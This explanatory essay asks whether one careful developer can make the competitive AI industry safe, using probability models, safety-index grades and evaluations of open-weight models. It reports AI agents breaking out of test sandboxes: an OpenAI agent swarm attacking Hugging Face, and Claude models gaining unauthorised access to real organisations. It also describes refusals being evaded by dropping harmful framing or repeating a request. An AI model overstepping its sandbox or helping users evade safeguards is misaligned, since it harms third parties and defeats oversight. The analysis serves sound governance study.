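# Whether one careful AI developer makes a competitive industry safe

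## The claim and the premises it rests on

Several companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, and they differ in how much they spend on testing them and protecting them against misuse. A common argument in AI governance is that the risk of catastrophe depends on all of these companies, so one company's good conduct only partly protects the public. Others reply that one careful company can lead the rest of the industry to be more careful.

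The systems in dispute are general-purpose AI models, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised job. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. A developer makes such a model by feeding very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units, until the output improves. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations try. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

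The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which has Chinese and Western contributors, defines the frontier by what models can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power. The frontier therefore moves as models improve, and a model can fall behind it and still do everything that worried people when it was the best available.

### Closed models, open weights and safeguards

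The weights of a finished model are a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the files private, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, refuse some, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, run them privately and modify them. Researchers and poorer institutions gain a lot from this, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and the developer does not see what they do with it. A thief who copies a closed model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloaded an open one, so protection against theft counts as a safety measure.

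A safeguard is any measure that makes a model less likely to cause harm. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and screen its inputs and outputs. They may also confine a model that acts on its own to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers layer them, but even layered safeguards can fail. An update in the same series of reviews, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. The figure is a year old, and developers had been getting better at resisting some kinds of attack, but it shows that a developer's care does not guarantee safety.

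A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. One of the people who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes it in *responsible scaling policy v3* as a conditional statement that it isn't safe to train a model with capability X unless mitigation Y is in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. To guard against this, the company lists programs that block dangerous requests, extra access for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find a way past the blocks, and security controls. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or revised such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks remain mostly voluntary, although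 a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

### Three kinds of harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack on a hospital or designing a pathogen. Accidents are unintended harms from ordinary use, such as when a model gives false medical advice or writes faulty code that someone relies on. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

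Bengio and colleagues put accidents and loss of control under one heading, malfunctions. They are worth separating when discussing an industry with several developers. The number of accidents probably grows with the number of users, as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, says in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. But a loss of control could begin inside a developer's own test environment, before the model has any users. Effects of widespread use, such as job losses, differ from both because they could arise even if every model worked as its developer intended.

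Most of these harms are far from catastrophic. Anthropic uses that word only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Bad health advice is far less severe than that, but an accident in software that runs a power grid might come close.

Loss of control used to be the most speculative of the three. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task, and that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic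 damage. People stopped the attack, so it doesn't meet the definition of loss of control. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, agrees with an international scientific panel that this outcome gives no assurance about more capable systems.

### The premises

The argument involves two developers with similar capabilities, one of which spends more on testing, security and safeguards than the other. No particular company is assumed to fit either role. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that neither was acting responsibly. A single company can also be careful in one decision and less careful in another. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after it found that its model Astra was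 extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, it then released Astra even though the testers had told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe.

Total risk is the chance of catastrophic harm from all developers' systems together. The claim then runs as follows.

1. Catastrophic harm can come from any capable developer's system.
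2. Less careful developers reach a given capability before society has adapted to it.
3. Rivals do not become careful because one developer is, and competition may wear down the careful one.
4. So one developer's care cannot keep total risk low.
5. So some measure must reach the least careful developer.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims, each of which evidence could overturn. If all three are true, 4 is hard to deny. Moving from 4 to 5 also requires that people want total risk to be low and that some measure would reach the least careful developers without doing more harm than it prevents.

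The incidents of 2026 support premise 1 because more than one company had them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to *Who Can Say No?*, it found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet, though this is one executive's forecast. The incidents show that serious failures happen at developers who talk a great deal about safety, but not how probable a catastrophic failure is.

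Premise 2 compares the lag, which is how long a capability takes to spread from one developer to another, with how long everyone else takes to adapt. In late 2025, open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by less than a year. Adapting includes utilities hardening their networks, software makers fixing flaws and governments learning to handle incidents. If the lag were twenty years, the claim would be weak, since the world would have two decades to build defences before a careless developer caught up. Governments show little sign of adapting quickly. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for such things as controlling deployment or sharing incident reports. This measures institutional arrangements, though, so a country could score badly even if its banks and hospitals patched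 their systems in good time.

Most of the controversy is about premise 3. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So no company wants to be the first to slow down, even if all of them believe a slowdown would make AI safer. Unilateral restraint, which means slowing down or adding costly safeguards with no assurance that rivals will do the same, looks like a way to lose. A race to the bottom follows when each developer lowers its safeguards because others have done so or because it expects them to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that every company ends up investing less in safety than it would like while their relative positions stay about the same, which makes this a collective action problem.

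People close to the industry describe the problem in similar terms. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites insiders who think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that they compete with one another and with China, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for very large stock market listings. This is testimony about motives, and some of it comes from people with an interest in the answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which sets out the same collective action problem, cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable product can all change the outcome. Airlines, for example, compete hard and rarely crash,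 although they also have regulators.

The conclusion in 4 now has support inside the industry. Anthropic writes that what matters from a societal perspective is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole. Amodei draws the further conclusion in 5. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that he argues a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, and that he wants a rule that binds all relevant developers at once. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He says big companies can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models cannot. Sacks may be right about who would gain, but his objection does not challenge premises 1 to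 3. It concerns whether an acceptable measure exists, which is the extra step that 5 requires.

### The case for a careful leader

The opposing view starts from what the careful developer does with its own models. If it serves a third of all users, those users get a product that is less likely to harm them or to help them harm others. A developer that reaches a dangerous capability first also has time to hold the model back, warn people, and let defenders use it before attackers have anything comparable. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, well-built AI is likely to be among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly.

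A careful developer can also influence other companies. Until someone tries a safeguard, any company can claim that it would be ruinously expensive. Once a competitor adopts it and still makes money, that claim is no longer convincing, and legislators who want to require the safeguard have a working example to copy. Amodei calls this a race to the top and describes one way it works. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the press sometimes have a similar influence.

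The essay gives no numbers for that story and doesn't indicate that anyone outside the company has checked it. At least one similar case is public. In September 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access like that of an employee, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) calls this excellent but adds that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised.

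If the race to the top is strong enough, premise 3 is false and 4 no longer follows. The conclusion in 5 could still hold on other grounds. Amodei defends the race to the top and asks for binding legislation in the same essay, and he grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The two sides are therefore closer on law than they first appear. They disagree about how much and how soon rivals respond to a good example.

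### Three questions that people run together

One developer's care raises three questions: whether it reduces risk at all, whether it reduces risk enough, and whether it justifies that developer's taking part in the race. Each requires a different comparison, but people often present an answer to one as an answer to another.

A developer that takes care almost certainly creates less risk than it would if it took less care, if only because its own users will have fewer accidents. Care may do less to prevent misuse, because a user whom one model refuses can turn to another that will help.

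Whether care reduces risk enough depends on how total risk compares with the level people would accept, and there is no agreed figure for that level. The conclusion in 4 answers only this question, so someone can accept it entirely and still think that a careful developer does a lot of good.

It is much harder to judge whether care justifies taking part, because the comparison is with a world in which the developer stayed out, and any speed it adds to the race counts against it. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better from the front, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He holds that a company run in this way can bring the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and drawing others into both. If the "top" is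 still woefully inadequate, as he thinks, this is a bad trade, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can pull its rivals upward to some extent without being in the lead. A developer could be far more careful than its competitors and still leave the world in more danger by competing. But the others might race just as fast without it, in which case its departure would remove the most careful participant without slowing the race.

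Some politicians want all developers to stop racing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it wasn't. Points 1 to 5 don't settle this dispute, because a ban on every developer would be a common rule, as mandatory testing would.

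## How the risks from several developers add up

Premise 1 is that catastrophic harm can come from any capable developer's system. Choosing a careful developer's product doesn't protect anyone from this harm, because the people who suffer from a failure are often not the developer's customers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles that might have had a brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car, and owning a different make doesn't make a pedestrian safer. They expect the same of AI. If a company put a system with a badly specified goal in charge of something critical, the disaster could harm a large part of society that had never bought or used the system.

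A developer doesn't have to be reckless to cause such a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, points out that even purely altruistic companies would face what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning groups each judge, on imperfect information, whether an action is safe, the chance that at least one misjudges and goes ahead rises with the number of groups. To illustrate, if five developers each had a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one released it would be 41%.

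So premise 1 looks sound, at least for harms that spread beyond a developer's own users. The stronger claim that the world is only as safe as its least safe developer is true for some kinds of harm but not others, depending on how the developers' efforts combine.

### Three rules for combining efforts

Protection from an AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because everyone can benefit from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains why markets may supply too little of it. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to rely on what others spend. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a similar point about society's ability to withstand AI failures. The benefits of that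 ability spread across many people, while the costs fall on whoever has to slow down or pay for standby capacity.

How much safety the world gets from a given set of efforts is a separate question. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases, building on earlier work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Varian was interested in computer systems but uses a walled city to explain the cases. The wall builders' efforts are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The chance that the city withstands an attack rises with a quantity F, which is calculated differently in each case.

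- Sum of efforts: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The strength of the wall depends on all the builders' work put together. Everyday accidents with AI behave much like this, because each developer's users add to the total.
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The wall varies in height, and attackers come over the lowest part. The AI example is a dangerous model that anyone can download, since a determined attacker will go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.
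- Best shot: F = max(x₁, …, xₙ). There are several walls and only the highest one matters. The AI example is a defence that one developer discovers and everyone else can then use.

Blomquist and colleagues apply the same three rules to AI safety. They compare the weakest link to disease control, where an outbreak in one country can cross borders, and they suggest that methods for proving that software behaves as intended could be a best shot. They also argue that the remedy should fit the problem, because it is a waste of time to negotiate an international agreement if one organisation can do the job alone, or to concentrate on individual companies if none can.

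Many real systems mix the three, as Varian notes. Software security is one of them. When one developer's model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, someone can write a fix that works for everybody, which is a best shot. But every hospital and bank has to install the fix, and attackers will look for the ones that haven't. The developer also has to share what it found. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which some safety research, such as work on interpreting how a model works inside, can also make models more capable. A company or government may therefore keep such work to itself. With defences, then, the least safe developer doesn't determine how safe everyone is, because one developer can protect the whole world if it shares its discovery and others use it.

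Adding developers can make safety better or worse, depending on how their efforts combine. In Varian's model, each participant weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of its own effort. If these costs vary, extra participants make a system more reliable when reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, because one of them may have a low cost of effort. They make it less reliable when it depends on the weakest link, because one of them may have a high cost. In that case, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all, and the others gain nothing by doing more.

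One advantage of the weakest-link rule is that a participant who slacks can't count on anyone else to make up the shortfall. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride, or rely on the efforts of others, least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. The result applies less well to AI, because much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company that caused it, which gives the company less reason to prevent it.

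Sometimes effort pays off only if the total passes a threshold. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which players had to invest enough together to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold was or what would happen beyond it, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about how much risk is too much and can't see how the others intend to respond.

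### Accidents in ordinary use

Of the risks from AI, everyday accidents such as harmful health advice come closest to simply adding up across developers. Each developer's contribution to the total is its number of users multiplied by the rate at which its product harms them.

In a hypothetical market of 100 million users, a careless developer's product causes 10 serious accidents a year per million users, and a careful developer's causes 2. If both developers were careless, there would be 1,000 accidents a year. If the careful developer serves 60 million people, the total is 120 + 400 = 520, a reduction of nearly half, even though its rival has changed nothing. If it serves only 5 million, the total is 10 + 950 = 960, a difference hardly anyone outside its customer base would notice. So for accidents of this kind, the benefit of a developer's care depends on how many people use its product,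 and it is false that the industry is "only as safe as the least safe developer."

GovAI suggests that structural risks, the harms from AI reshaping institutions and incentives, might also grow with each new deployment. The slogan is false for these risks too, although a developer's safeguards may do little about harms that don't depend on a model going wrong, such as job losses.

The risk of a catastrophe is the chance that at least one accident is large enough to be one. Separate cases of bad advice don't add up to a catastrophe, however many there are.

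### Catastrophic accidents and loss of control

Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i's systems cause a catastrophe in a given year, whether through an ordinary accident on a huge scale or through loss of control. The chance that this developer gets through the year without one is 1 − pᵢ. If the developers' accidents are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, then the chance that all of them get through is the product of these terms. Total risk is whatever remains:

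Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The table shows this calculation for five developers. The probabilities are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. GovAI notes that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophic outcomes are rare and there is little evidence.

| Annual risk at each developer | Calculation | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|
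| All five at 5% | 1 − 0.95⁵ | 22.6% |
| One at 1%, four at 5% | 1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁴ | 19.4% |
| One at zero, four at 5% | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 18.5% |
| All five at 1% | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |

In the second row, one developer has cut its own risk by four fifths, and total risk has fallen by about a seventh. Cutting that developer's risk to zero would lower the total only slightly more, to 18.5%, because the other four developers' risk remains. All five have to improve to get the total below 5%. If the real figures were anything like these, one developer's care could not keep total risk low, as the argument concludes. But the careful developer has still cut the annual risk of catastrophe by more than three percentage points, which is a lot of good for one company to do.

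The slogan is too optimistic here. In the first row, the least safe developer has a 5% risk, but the world's risk is more than four times that because every developer adds its own. When the individual risks are small, the formula's result is close to their sum (25% in the first row and 5% in the last), so catastrophic accidents also roughly follow the sum rule.

The risks also accumulate over time. Mengesha doubts that even 99% reliable preventive measures would guarantee containment in complex systems of people and technology. The formula gives some idea of why. If the risks stayed constant and independent, five developers that each had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in any given year would together have about a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years.

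The slogan that an industry is only as safe as its least safe developer is more accurate when developers' risks are very unequal. Suppose one developer has a 20% annual risk and four others have 1% each, for a total risk of 23.2%. Most of that total, though not all, comes from the least safe developer. Eliminating the risk from one of the four careful developers would lower the total only to 22.4%, while reducing the least safe developer's risk to 1% would lower it to 4.9%.

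### When failures are linked

Accidents at different developers are probably not independent. Companies hire from the same pool of researchers, learn from one another's publications and may use some of the same software. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research in AI safety and AI ethics, quotes a warning that systems built partly on the same components "could have common vulnerabilities and failure modes". It found only six papers connecting the two fields on the collective safety of many AI systems.

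If we exclude disasters that require two companies' systems to act together, total risk is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of the individual risks, however the developers' failures are linked. For five developers that each have a 5% annual risk, the total is between 5% and 25%. It is 25% if no two developers ever fail in the same year, and 5% if they always fail together because of a shared flaw.

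With perfect overlap, total risk equals the risk of the least safe developer, and the slogan is literally true. If one of the five developers cut its risk to 1% while the others stayed at 5%, total risk would remain 5%, because every disaster the careful developer avoided would still happen at the others.

A more plausible case lies in between. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a shared flaw causes all five developers to fail, and that unrelated causes raise each developer's overall risk to 5%. The chance that at least one fails is then about 16%, lower than the 22.6% for independent failures. But the chance that all five fail in the same year is at least 2%, compared with about one in three million for independent failures.

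Correlation therefore makes it less likely that any system fails in a given year, but much more likely that all of them fail at once. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, correlation reduces the risk. But if society could contain one failure with the help of other developers' systems, correlation probably increases the risk, because the same flaw would disable those systems too. This weakens the hope that well-built AI will protect people from carelessly built AI, since the two may have more in common than their developers' reputations suggest.

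Systems from different developers might also affect one another. GovAI describes a risky model with a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event. A second such model could double that chance, and if several escaped, they could amplify one another's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that one kind of failure can trigger another, as when misuse allows a system to go wrong in ways nobody intended. These harms require more than one system, so no individual pᵢ includes them, and total risk could exceed the sum of the pᵢ. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of developers, since five developers make ten pairs and ten make forty-five.

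It is unclear how much weight to give the risk that rival companies' AI agents will act together. Many agents acted together in the attack on Hugging Face, but they all came from one developer, so the attack is weak evidence that agents from different companies would do the same. Still, a careful developer that tests its model only in isolation could miss this danger. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* quotes another paper's warning that making each agent safe is not enough when several interact.

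The claim that an industry is "only as safe as the least safe developer" is partly true for loss of control. The total risk is at least as high as the riskiest developer's, however careful the others are. But the total may be several times higher than that, in which case more care by any developer reduces it.

### Misuse and substitution

The weakest-link rule fits misuse better than it fits accidents because an attacker can choose which model to use. If one model refuses to help with a crime, the attacker can try another, which is called substitution. A single capable open-weight model may be enough.

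A simple formula captures how much this matters. Suppose that a share m of would-be attackers go to the careful developer's model first, that the developer blocks every one of them, and that a fraction s of those it blocks then succeed elsewhere. The developer prevents only the attempts that it blocks and that don't succeed elsewhere:

Share of attempts prevented = m(1 − s)

With m = 0.6 and s = 0.9, this is 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of all attempts. With s = 0.5, it is 30%. These figures are also illustrations. The assumption that the developer blocks every attacker is optimistic, because skilled attackers have often got past safeguards in tests. If the developer blocked only half of all the attackers it faced, the results would be 3% and 15%.

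The careful developer has some influence over m, but s depends mostly on everyone else. When s fell from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example, the careful developer's safeguards became five times as valuable, although the safeguards hadn't changed. A measure that reached the less careful developers would therefore reduce risk in two ways, by stopping attacks on their own models and by leaving the people whom the careful developer turns away without an alternative.

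At s = 1 the formula gives zero, but safeguards that achieve nothing when one developer adopts them alone could still prevent most attacks if every developer had them. GovAI illustrates this with a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because the other four mines would have caused the disease anyway, yet the worker still dies. A company might reason the same way and conclude that its safeguards are pointless.

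#### When one developer's safeguards make no difference

In an October 2025 brief on companies that compare their safeguards with those of competitors, GovAI listed three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without changing the risk of misuse. GovAI assumed that the two companies' models were equally capable, and it did not claim that the list was complete. If all three conditions held, the company's extra safeguards would have made no difference to misuse.

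One condition is that attackers know about the model with weaker safeguards. GovAI calls this questionable. Information about what a model can do may not be public, and an attacker may pick a famous model over an obscure one that would help more. If the famous model has good safeguards, the attacker may never find out that another model would have been easier to misuse.

Attackers must also be able to switch models easily. GovAI rates this as questionable too, although it thinks switching is probably easy in most cases. The exceptions include moving from a closed model to an open-weight one, which may require computing power and some technical skill. Someone who can use a chatbot may not be able to set up a large model on rented hardware.

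Finally, an attacker must gain nothing extra from using two weakly protected models together instead of one. GovAI considers this unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than any of them could alone.

These verdicts are reasoned judgements, and the brief has no data on how real attackers choose their models. If the verdicts are right, one developer's safeguards usually prevent some misuse, because ignorance and inconvenience both keep s below 1. The formula can't account for the effect of combining models, because it assumes that an attacker who finds help elsewhere loses nothing by being refused.

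A modest drop in the number of attempts may not reduce catastrophic risk by the same proportion. The people who give up after one refusal are likely to be the least determined and the least skilled, and they were probably the least likely to cause a catastrophe. A well-funded group will look for the weaker model, learn to run it and keep trying. If the 6% of attempts in the example all came from people who would have failed anyway, the careful developer would have prevented no disasters. But the main worry about AI and biological weapons is that AI could make amateurs dangerous, and the inconvenience of switching models is most likely to stop amateurs.

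The careful developer's share of attackers may also be smaller than its share of ordinary users. Attackers who already know which models refuse will skip them, so a company with 60% of the market could have a much lower m. Better safeguards might lower m further by giving the company a reputation that sends attackers to its rivals before it can block or report them.

The slogan is also partly true of misuse, but how true depends on the attacker. It is almost exactly true for a skilled, patient group that can get a capable model without working safeguards, but false for someone who knows only one or two famous chatbots and has neither the skill nor the patience to look for anything else.

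## How unequal safety practice is, and how soon others catch up

A determined attacker needs a model that is both capable and poorly protected. According to Premise 2, less careful developers will supply one before society has adapted to what it can do. Whether this happens depends on how much developers differ on safety and how many months the most capable developers are ahead of the rest.

### Grades for nine companies

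The broadest public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about. A company's overall score is the average of its area scores, on a scale from 4 (an A) to 0 (an F). The table gives the overall results and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" means readiness for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

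| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
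| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic scores 2.33 points higher than Mistral but is still 1.34 points short of an A. The companies differ a lot, and even the best of them is mediocre by the reviewers' standards. Nationality explains little of the differences, since one of the three failing companies is American, one is Chinese and one is European.

The main weakness of the index is that reviewers can grade only what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely publish that information. A company that tested its models thoroughly but disclosed little would therefore score badly, while one that ignored its own well-written documents could score well. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety framework, so their grades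 largely reflect Chinese regulation.

A few of the indicators are also odd measures of safety. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, so an outsider can't tell how much these affected the grades. The nine companies also don't include Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, whose Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model that government testers had examined.

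### Tests of the models themselves

Testing a model directly avoids some of these problems, and it doesn't require the developer's cooperation if the weights are public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, downloaded Z.ai's open-weight model and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

The testers began with 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test in which a model gets a known flaw in the Chrome browser's V8 engine and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks, which had no openly malicious framing, so it seems that an attacker can avoid refusals by not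 stating a harmful purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so some answers may have been wrong.

All of this describes the model as Z.ai released it, and CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Anyone who has the files can remove the refusals, so it may not matter much that testers disagree about GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks. CAISI found it moderately robust, while F5's *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards* gives it 46.58 on the security company's own index, compared with 81.13 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

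British testers have had similar experiences, which matters because a US agency comparing American models with Chinese ones might be suspected of favouring the American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and met little resistance from either. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. UK AISI and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

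These are three models from three Chinese companies, so they are weak evidence about the average developer. But the average matters less for misuse than for accidents, because a user refused by one model needs only one other model that will help.

### Careful developers also fail

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest grades in the safety index, but models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The grades don't reflect these failures because the index only covers evidence up to 3 June, before either company disclosed them. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

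A secure sandbox is one of the more basic safeguards, and both companies got it wrong, so "careful" is a matter of degree. A developer graded C+ probably runs a lower risk than one graded F, but it would be wrong to put its risk near zero.

The lower-graded companies have disclosed nothing similar, but that does not show they are just as safe. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own test transcripts. A developer that keeps no such transcripts, or never reads them, has nothing to disclose. A count of published incidents therefore makes the companies that look for them appear less safe.

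According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the attack. A model from a developer with a D- therefore helped protect the company from the agents of a developer with a C. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, sees this as a reason to favour openness, since the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic the article also quotes, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

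### How far behind the others are

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

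"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the data, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on the strict standard. But K2.6's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159, so on the lenient standard it might have been level with a newer model.

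AISI's estimate covers only hacking. Its testers gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. They also used simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires an attack of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attacked it ten times. For each open-weight model, AISI then found the closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between their release dates. It regards the network results as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

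The table lists these results alongside CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the DeepSeek result.

| Source | Open-weight model | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the strict standard) |
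| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

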